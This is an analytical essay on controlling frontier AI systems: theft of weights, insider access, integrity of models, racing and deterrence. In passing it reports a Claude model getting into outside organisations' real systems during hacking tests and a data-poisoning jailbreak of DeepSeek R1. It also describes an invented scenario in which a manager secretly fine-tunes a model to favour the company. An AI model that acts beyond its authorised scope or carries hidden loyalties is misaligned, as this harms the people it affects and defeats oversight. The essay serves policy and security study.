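# When tighter control over AI systems helps and when it entrenches the wrong holders

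## What is controlled, who holds it and who is kept out

An AI model is a program that a company trains by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers until the network answers and acts well. The strongest models of 2026 prove theorems, help design drugs and find flaws in software. A model that can find a flaw can also help someone exploit it. So the companies that train these models, and increasingly governments, try to control who can copy a model, who can use it and who learns what it does.

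That control protects the public from criminals and spies who want the same tools. It also leaves the tools with whoever already has them, and it can keep out people who might have noticed or objected to what the owners were doing. When control over an AI system tightens, it therefore matters both who becomes safer and who becomes more powerful, because they are often different people.

### What there is to take

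Training an AI model produces a file of learned numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want this file most. Building the model from scratch takes data, technique and computing power, and training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes only the architecture (the layout of the network before training), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and some computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Nobody monitors the requests a thief sends to a stolen copy.

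Training methods, including the architecture, are harder to guard than weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of weights, and many more people need to know the architecture to do their jobs. A rival that gets only the methods still has to pay for a training run, but it can reuse the methods on its next model.

Most people have no access to the weights. They send requests to a model running on the company's computers and get answers back, and the company can log the requests, refuse them or cut the user off. A competitor can still copy some of the model's abilities by collecting a great many answers and training its own model to imitate them, a technique called *distillation*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, counts an attempt as successful if it involves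 roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real gain in the imitator's skill at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology.

A *guardrail-free model* follows instructions without the refusals built into the public version. Companies routinely make these to find out the worst a model can do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites one that Anthropic used to measure how much its Mythos Preview model helps people with virology protocols. Anthropic's models are also tested on hacking without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which the company calls standard practice in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

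Some guardrails are separate from the model's weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and route them to a weaker model. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would not get the classifiers, and could train away the model's own refusals.

Information about what a model can do or has done is also worth controlling. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are not publishing their methods, which an attacker could use without stealing the models.

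Secrecy about past conduct is a harder problem, because often only the company has the records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had got into the real systems of outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). A configuration error had connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions that Anthropic had "failed to fully answer", including whether the three cases were the only ones, which Casar could not check himself because he did not have the transcripts.

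### Three kinds of control

Preventing theft, restricting who may use a model and preventing disclosure by staff are separate tasks. A company can get stricter about any one without changing the other two.

Anthropic's August report lists ten measures to protect model weights from theft, including hardware security keys, approval by two people before anyone gets access to the file, and a cap on the rate at which data can leave the network. The cap works because the file is so big. At one megabyte a second, for example, two terabytes would take about 23 days to get out. But the cap doesn't limit who can use the model while it stays on the network. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it on models outside their assigned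 work. They had access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors never obtained the weights, so a lower cap would not have affected them.

Rules about use can also change while the security around a model's weights stays the same. On the day Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyone, it offered the same underlying model under another name, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with the hacking safeguards lifted. Each version has its own list of permitted users, which Anthropic can change without altering the weights.

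Staff can disclose information about a model without anyone stealing a file or gaining unauthorised access. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The public learned something important about those models without gaining access to them. A company that wanted to prevent such reports would tighten contracts, tell fewer people about its models and perhaps monitor staff messages, but these measures would do little to stop a hacker from stealing the weights. According to the December statement on cryptography, the companies also protected information and models separately, restricting access to the findings and, as a distinct step, tightening security around their most capable models.

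The three affect one another. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes the legitimate routes, since stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation make a stolen copy worth more by comparison. Secrecy about security gives attackers less information, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the security is any good. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of its ten protective measures and did not identify which six. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 sets out the company's rule, which is to redact what would increase misuse or expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit. The company shows the full text to its technical staff and to some outside reviewers, and asks those reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. This review is a real check, although Anthropic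 chooses who carries it out.

### Holders, outsiders and insiders

A *holder* is a person or body that lawfully controls an AI system, such as a company's leadership or a government. One model can have more than one holder. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). OpenAI ran the model and the government could veto who used it, so both were holders.

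An *outsider* is anyone without authorised access, whatever their motive. Ransomware gangs, foreign intelligence services, journalists and rival firms are all outsiders. This is part of the difficulty with tighter control, because a measure that keeps out a ransomware gang will usually keep out a journalist too.

An *insider* is anyone with authorised access, from a junior engineer to the chief executive, and the term includes contractors. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors that supplied them, worked on the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. The contractors who obtained the API key were insiders because they had legitimate access to the platform, which they used to reach models they were not supposed to access.

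People can also have different levels of access to a model. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators, in confidence, how many people can send requests to an internal model, how many can *fine-tune* it (train it further to change its behavior) and how many can access the weights. They want a separate count for versions without guardrails. Someone who can only send requests can misuse a model, but altering or stealing it requires deeper access.

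The chief executive is unusual in being both an insider and, alone or with a board, the holder. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign adversary as reasons an insider might go wrong, but they don't list an instruction from the top of the company. The omission is natural, since their guide asks the company to report on its own staff. But a firm could follow the guide closely and still have no way to deal with misconduct by the people who sign the report.

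### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality and integrity. *Confidentiality* means keeping models and information from unauthorised people. *Integrity* means keeping a model free of secret or unauthorised changes. Banerjee classes theft of weights, training data or algorithms as a failure of confidentiality, and tampering with the model, its training data or the machines that train and run it as a failure of integrity.

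Protection against theft and protection against tampering can each fail without the other. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, so no one needs to steal them. But in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator corrupted the model by planting text in public code repositories. The text entered its training data, and users could then get past the model's guardrails. *AI Integrity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the case.

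Suppose nobody can steal anything from a company, but a senior manager wants its model to favour the company's interests when customers ask for advice. The manager has training examples written for this purpose and tells an engineer with fine-tuning access to run them. Two people approve the job, as the rules require, but both report to the manager. The new weights replace the old ones in the same secure storage. No alarm goes off, because every security key was genuine and no data left the building, and customers go on using a model with the same name as before. The system has kept the model confidential but failed to protect its integrity, because the change is secret from everyone who relies on the model, even though the manager who ordered it had authorised access.

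The example is invented, but researchers take the possibility seriously. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, lists an AI company executive among those a model might secretly serve. Research on preventing theft is not enough to address this risk. RAND's study, which sorts defences into five security levels, covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not their integrity. IAPS says integrity has generally received too little attention, whereas companies already protect a system's availability because customers notice outages.

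Even an unintended change inside an AI company can stay hidden for a long time. From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting at Anthropic switched off the biological classifiers for all traffic from its human-feedback vendors, about 133 million exchanges. It also switched off the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to look at. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The fault affected the filters around the models, not the model weights, and seems to have been unintentional. But it went on for months at a company that was looking for such problems, and someone making such a change deliberately would presumably take more care to hide it.

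### The position in late 2026

All this matters more because the public cannot use the same models as the companies. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and the gap has not closed since. In August it disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", apparently stronger than its best released model, which staff were using heavily for coding and for generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. By November, according to Mills's sources, both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than anything on sale, and people in both companies were debating whether to reserve new frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Decisions about who may use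 the strongest systems therefore rest with a small number of executives and, since the summer, officials.

Withholding the methods behind the cryptography findings makes people safer, including those who have never heard of Anthropic or OpenAI, because it gives everyone who depends on the old mathematics some time to replace it. Both companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, only a few people at the two companies and in government know exactly what is weak, and everyone else has to take their word for how serious the problem is.

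## How the value of security depends on holders and outsiders

Few people would want Anthropic and OpenAI to publish their attack on the old cryptography next week. It is harder to say whether the companies should be free to withhold any finding from anyone for as long as they like. The two cases differ in how much danger secrecy removes and how much it adds. People who argue about AI security often mention only the danger it removes or only the danger it adds.

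### The argument

The worry about tighter control rests on five claims:

1. A powerful AI system can do great harm if someone misuses it.
2. Tighter control makes it less likely that outsiders will get the system.
3. The system stays with its holder, who might misuse it too.
4. Some kinds of tighter control make abuse by the holder more likely, because fewer people can see what the holder is doing, object to it or match it.
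5. Misuse by an outsider would not always do more damage than abuse by a holder.

If all this is true, a security measure can do more harm than good, and whether it does depends on the amounts.

Few people dispute that security keeps some thieves out, or that a lawful holder could misuse an AI system. Whether tighter control makes abuse more likely depends on the measure. A cap on how fast data can leave a network hides nothing from anyone, so it doesn't make abuse more likely. Secrecy does, because if only six people may know that a model exists, almost nobody can object when they misuse it.

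A holder who wanted to do damage would have the newest version of the model, the data centres to run a great many copies, and a legal right to run them. A thief would have one stolen version, whatever computing power he could find, and no reputation to lose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally, describes how a small group could stage a coup by using advanced AI in place of the many conspirators that coups used to need. A footnote adds that insiders or third parties who stole the system could also make such a coup possible. Holders and outsiders could therefore each commit crimes or seize power.

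Whether to lock up a dangerous model depends on the amounts involved as well as on who is more trustworthy. A company with a board and a safety team is surely a better owner than a ransomware gang, but some arithmetic shows why that isn't enough to justify locking the model up.

### A small model

What follows is an illustration. It comes from no published source, and its numbers are invented.

Pick a period, say the next two years. Let p be the chance that an outsider obtains the system and misuses it in that time, and q the chance that a holder abuses it. Let D_O be the harm from an outsider's misuse and D_H the harm from a holder's abuse, in whatever common unit one likes. The expected harm is then p × D_O + q × D_H. A security measure lowers p, may move q either way, and has a cost C in the same unit. It helps if

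(fall in p) × D_O > (rise in q) × D_H + C

AI companies have to pay for security equipment, but the policy researcher Miles Brundage says in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the main burden is that security slows everyone's work. Safety research slows down too, because much of it involves trying things out on the strongest model available, and strict security lets fewer people do that.

If the cost is negligible and q rises, tightening control helps when D_H ÷ D_O is less than the fall in p divided by the rise in q.

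Suppose a government laboratory cuts the number of staff who can reach its model weights from 400 to 20. The chance that an outsider steals and misuses the weights falls from 30% to 10%. But fewer people can now notice what the laboratory's leaders, who hold the weights, do with them, so the chance of abuse by the holders rises from 2% to 5%. The first risk falls by 20 percentage points and the second rises by 3, so the measure helps unless abuse by the holders would be more than about 6.7 times (20/3) as harmful as misuse by an outsider.

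Now suppose a company shuts out its outside evaluators, forbids its teams to discuss their work with each other, and reserves its best model for the chief executive's circle. These measures also make theft and misuse 20 points less likely. But q starts higher for this holder, at 10%, and the measures raise it to 35%. They therefore do net harm if D_H exceeds 0.8 × D_O (20/25), which includes the case where the two harms are equal.

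Other measures restrain the holder as well as outsiders. Suppose a company requires two people to approve any request to copy or change the weights, including the chief executive's, and one of the two doesn't report to the chief executive. Again p falls from 30% to 10%, but q also falls, from 2% to 1%. The rule helps at any ratio of the harms, as long as its drawbacks don't outweigh the harm it prevents.

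In a final example, a defence ministry has a model that is already very hard to steal. The chance of a theft is 1%, and a thief would misuse the model with 90% probability, so p, the chance of theft followed by misuse, is 0.9%. The ministry halves p to 0.45% by forbidding staff to discuss the model with anyone outside the project, including the legislators who are supposed to oversee it. The rule also raises the chance that the ministry itself abuses the model from 5% to 8%. If abuse by the ministry would do as much harm as misuse by a thief, the rule adds more than six times as much expected harm as it removes.

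| Measure | p | q | Expected harm if either kind of misuse does 100 units of damage (cost ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cuts access to weights | 30% → 10% | 2% → 5% | 32 → 15 |
| Company shuts out evaluators and divides its staff | 30% → 10% | 10% → 35% | 40 → 45 |
| Company requires independent approval | 30% → 10% | 2% → 1% | 32 → 11 |
| Ministry forbids staff to talk to legislators | 0.9% → 0.45% | 5% → 8% | 5.9 → 8.45 |

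Once he has the model, the thief in the ministry's case is 18 times as likely as the ministry to misuse it. The rule is still bad, because he was very unlikely to get the model. The decision depends on how much the risk changes, which can't be determined by ranking the characters of the people involved.

A ranking can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a holder is very untrustworthy, with a 40% chance of abusing its model, and a cap on outgoing data would cut p from 30% to 10% without affecting q. The cap is worth having, because letting thieves in wouldn't make the holder any less likely to abuse the model.

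Security can at most reduce p to zero. If p is 0.9%, even perfect security would lower it by only 0.9 percentage points. If the two harms are equal, any measure that raised q by a full point would therefore increase expected harm.

### Linked risks

Adding the expected harms from theft and abuse works even if one makes the other more likely, but it assumes that when both happen, the total damage is the sum of the two harms. The total could be less than that if a thief publishes the model, because the holder loses exclusive access and may be able to do less with it. It could be more if two reckless groups turn copies of the same model on each other.

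The links matter most when estimating how much a measure would change each risk. A theft might frighten a government into taking over a laboratory and closing it to outsiders, so preventing the theft could lower q as well as p. A holder's conduct can also raise p. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if one country raced to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost every mental task), its adversaries would see the effort as a threat to their existence that justified espionage and even military action. Secrecy at home could therefore lead to more espionage.

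### Many outsiders and several holders

Many outsiders may want a model, and only one has to misuse it to cause harm. Suppose 100 groups are trying to get a model and each has a 0.3% chance of obtaining and misusing it. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. Security that shuts out 90 of the groups lowers that to about 3%. The number of outsiders is probably the best general argument for strong security, because people can watch, sue or vote out a particular holder but can't vet everyone who might want a copy of the model.

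In practice, thieves' chances of success aren't independent. One flaw can let in many groups, and a single thief can post the weights online, after which security can no longer protect that model. But many outsiders wouldn't misuse a model if they had it. Keeping out a reporter, for example, doesn't change p and may raise q.

Having several holders can make abuse more or less likely, depending on what each can do alone. Suppose three companies have models of similar strength, and each has an independent 5% chance of abusing its own. The chance that at least one does so is about 14%, although the damage should be limited because none of them has exclusive access. If instead two holders with the same independent 5% chances share one model, and neither can use it without the other, the chance of abuse is 0.25%. It would be higher if the two colluded or the same person could put pressure on both.

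The arrangement between OpenAI and the Trump administration over GPT-5.6 Sol lacked this kind of protection. The government could veto customers, but that gave it no obvious way to stop OpenAI from abusing the model in-house. Officials could also approve only the customers they liked, with no obvious way for OpenAI to prevent it.

### Guessing at the numbers

Nobody can estimate p or q to the nearest percentage point, because models this capable are new and there is no long record of similar thefts and abuses to count.

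Some decisions need only very rough estimates. If the government laboratory's measure could raise q by anywhere from one to ten points, the break-even ratio of harms is between 2 and 20, so anyone who thinks the two harms are about equal can approve the measure without knowing more. The decision about the secretive company needs a more precise estimate. If its measures raised q by 15 points instead of 25, the break-even ratio would be 1.3 instead of 0.8, and someone who thinks the harms are equal would approve the measures instead of rejecting them.

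A company can also assess a security measure without estimating p. It can list who could copy the weights before and after the measure, and do the same for who could notice an abuse, refuse to take part or tell someone. If the second list shrinks a lot and the first hardly changes, the measure is suspect.

The people who make these estimates usually work for the holder, which is a harder problem to fix. They have good information about attempted break-ins, but they find it awkward to estimate the chance that their own boss will abuse the system. Left to themselves, they will probably set q to zero, which makes any security measure look worthwhile if it is cheap enough. This is a reason to prefer measures that lower both risks, since nobody has to weigh one against the other.

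### The racing objection

The arithmetic so far takes it for granted that the AI system exists. Security may also affect how hard people try to build it.

In *Hot Take*, a short forum post, Peter Jordan argues that each improvement in security should make investing in AI and racing to build it more attractive. He compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can) might dominate everyone else.

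Security makes winning the race better and losing it worse, since a country that loses but steals the winner's model isn't behind for long. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sole possession is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that a theft leaves the two level. If the chance of theft is 80%, the expected gap between winning and losing is 20. If better security cuts that chance to 40%, the gap grows to 60, which gives both sides three times as much reason to hurry.

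Hurrying is dangerous because it leaves developers less time to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Armstrong and colleagues showing that the value of arriving first can weaken developers' incentives to be safe, and describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism. Accidents caused by haste should be counted separately among the harms of tightening, because they are neither theft nor abuse. In the laboratory example, where theft and abuse would each do 100 units of damage, tightening reduces expected damage by 17 units. If a racing disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, a rise of only 1.7 percentage points in its probability would cancel that benefit.

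That objection is serious in principle, but Jordan himself noticed a difficulty with it. If theft wiped out the rewards of developing AI, nobody should have been investing much under the weak security of the time, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round. Investors presumably either didn't expect a theft or didn't think it would cost them much. A thief also needs computing power and customers, and the company may have a better model by the time the thief gets them. If the risk of theft isn't holding companies back, reducing it won't speed them up much. Governments may be different, because a military lead loses much of its value once an enemy has the same technology.

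Weak security can also start a race. Suppose a company trains a model for ordinary commercial reasons, the model turns out to speed up AI research enormously, and a foreign government steals it immediately. The company's own government then locks down the laboratory, too late to prevent a race, and tries to stay ahead of a rival that the theft has made much stronger.

Leaving models easy to steal is also an odd way to discourage people from building them. It works only if people expect thefts to succeed, and a successful theft gives the thieves the model. Jordan grants that the case for more security is much stronger for anyone worried mainly about misuse.

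Whether rivals race also depends on what they can see of each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, at any speed from zero to one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so if both race at top speed, both profits grow at α − β.

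Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety. Both do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing if the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that racing brings. For example, if racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the threshold is 5% a year.

Firms may race even when both would be better off pacing themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own plan, but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's progress stays hidden until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

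In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and studies two firms that can each stop permanently. If the firms detect a stop too slowly, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing. Faster detection doesn't always help. When the firms trust each other moderately, a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait instead of stopping first. If detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

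These two papers are about hiding capabilities, which is different from guarding weights. A company can make its model almost impossible to copy and still tell its rivals, or let inspectors tell them, how capable the model is. The security raises the value of winning, but the disclosure means rivals don't have to race on the assumption that the company is secretly far ahead.

### The deterrence objection

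Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat a certain amount of vulnerability as useful. A state with sole access to superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. States that expect this have little reason to make a reckless bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

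Deterrence requires rivals to be able to see and interrupt each other's AI projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend inspections, talks about which activities would provoke sabotage, and responses that start small and increase in severity. They most want to deter AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, with each generation building the next. They advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They write that an opaque, heavily defended race "would instead invite panic and uncontrolled escalation."

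*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a worried state could threaten them only with missiles. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for any country that hopes to win the race. If its rivals' spying works, they keep up and it never gets a decisive lead, but if the spying fails, they may attack.

In the model, access by outsiders lowers q here, because a government that expects sabotage is less likely to try to seize dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues would still secure weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They object only to defences strong enough to keep out a superpower, which they think would make escalation more likely. So they disagree with advocates of security mostly about the last and most expensive layer. That layer may not be safe to leave out, because a criminal could find the same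 flaws that a foreign intelligence service can use, and AI is making flaws easier to find.

Many critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI projects for deterrence to work. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that chips and data centres are easier to track than new ideas about how to build models. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, and its developers needed much less hardware than their American competitors. A state could miss a breakthrough, or mistake an innocent purchase of chips for a threat and attack. Spying to monitor a project is also hard to separate from spying to copy it, so the openness meant to prevent a race could speed one up.

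In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that the plan is circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat. He also expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or large concentrations of computing power, which foreign governments can monitor more easily.

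Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that giving up a project is about as bad for a state as losing it to an attack, so the threat of attack may not persuade anyone to stop. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.

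Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of war comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposals. They expect the decisive period of automated research to last months or years, long enough for rivals to step in, and they think even a state determined to win would have to divert resources from research to defence. Their point about the source of the risk is fair, but it doesn't show that vulnerable projects make war less likely. If Arnold is right about how little spies can see, vulnerability might instead tempt a nervous government to strike early.

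MAIM also does little to protect the people who live under the holder. A foreign state has a strong interest in stopping a bid for world dominance, but not in stopping an American company from secretly tilting its models in its own favour or the Chinese government from using AI against dissidents. Its spies are also unlikely to publish what they learn. Yet Katzke and Futerman expect that a system that gave a state dominance abroad would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. They argue that racing makes this worse because the work has to go ahead quickly and in secret, without the public having a say.

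Some of the RAND critics prefer to rely on resilience. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining it with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering AI-enabled weapons, regardless of how the race goes. Their strategy conflicts with the advice to leave projects open to sabotage, but it would reduce the harm a hostile state could do with a powerful model, whether stolen or built.

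## The danger from outsiders and the dispute over open release

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about how far one superpower should be able to interfere with another's AI projects, but hardly anyone on either side wants criminals or terrorists to have the strongest models. The case for tight control against such outsiders is very strong, and much of it depends on what happens after a model is stolen.

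### What a thief gets

Stolen model weights take much less work to use than most industrial secrets, because they are a finished product rather than a design. Someone who steals the design of a jet engine still has to find the alloys, machine tools and engineers to build one. A copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original, and another thousand copies cost little more than the storage.

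Once a thief has a copy of a model, the owner can't refuse the thief's requests, log them or cut off access, as it can with a customer. The owner can't take the copy back either, so the model will keep working for as long as anyone wants to run it.

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Its examples were a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a leak that the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Those models couldn't do much for a skilled hacker, but the best models of late 2026 can. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two of them solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, a practice network in which the testers had planted no flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)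 called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

### Five grades of attacker

RAND's report on model weights describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a particular kind of attacker. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the scale from weights to training methods.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it takes to protect training methods |
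|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security hygiene |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Standard good practice in the industry |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and malicious insiders | Formal classification of data, a programme to catch insiders, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
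| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable cyber powers | Stricter separation still, perhaps with government help |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, and that companies could probably start on the third level now. They don't grade individual companies. Outsiders would struggle to do so, since Anthropic, for example, blacked out the caveats on six of its ten protective measures.

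Any AI company might well fail to keep out a superpower that badly wanted its best model. RAND said in 2024 that adequate security could take investment well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview in 2026 were not a foreign intelligence service, yet Anthropic learned of them only from an outside tip.

Some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without a government's help, which could change who controls the model. An agency that vets a company's researchers has a say in who works there and may want a say in other decisions.

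### Why training methods are harder to protect

A rival who learns a company's methods can build models more cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were three years out of date would need more than 20 times as much computing power to match a competitor.

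Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but methods are spread across code on engineers' laptops, documents, chat channels and the memories of everyone who worked on them. Many methods can also be described in a few words, so a cap on outgoing data wouldn't slow their spread. For example, a researcher can tell a friend at another company which change to the training process halved the cost of training, and the friend can use it there.

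The RAND team listed 44 ways an attacker might get such knowledge. The experts they consulted rated recruiting or befriending staff, and exploiting careless personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Attackers often don't need to break in, because employees reveal it in conference talks and casual conversation.

The main remedy is *compartmentalisation*, or dividing the work so that few people know the whole of it. The case for control is weaker here because compartments leave fewer people able to notice that the leadership is training a model for an undisclosed purpose. Restrictions that stop a researcher from talking to a rival can also stop her from talking to a regulator. In the break-even model, these measures may raise the chance of abuse by the holder while only slightly lowering the chance of misuse by outsiders, since methods leak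 anyway and whoever gets them still has to pay for a training run.

A company doesn't have to protect its weights and its methods equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Level 2 seems about right for most methods, but a technique that made it much easier to build a dangerous model would deserve more protection.

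### Linwei Ding and Google

One example of theft by an employee is the court case of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software that turn thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training AI models. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and he then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

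In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts each of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

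Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling as describing Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet he kept copying for about a year at one of the richest technology companies in the world. A more careful thief could presumably have taken more, and the most careful ones don't appear in court records. So the case is good evidence that insiders can steal AI secrets, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often they do.

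The Ding case is also a reason to check what officials say about outsiders. After the verdict, an FBI assistant director said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Seven months later, the judge ruled that the evidence didn't prove the intent that the espionage charges required. The theft was real, but the public only learned that part of the story was unproven because prosecutors had to defend it in open court. A company or government that investigates a theft in secret doesn't have to defend its claims that way.

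### The attacks of autumn 2026

Much of the damage that outsiders did with AI in 2026 did not involve stolen weights. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes how attackers used AI agents to turn software that security teams use to test their own defences on other people's systems. Reports have linked the most prominent of these tools, Artex, to an attack on the European Commission. Attackers' costs had fallen largely because such tools were widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to models without permission.

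On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented increase in incidents in the coming months, but experts had not yet seen attacks grow in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

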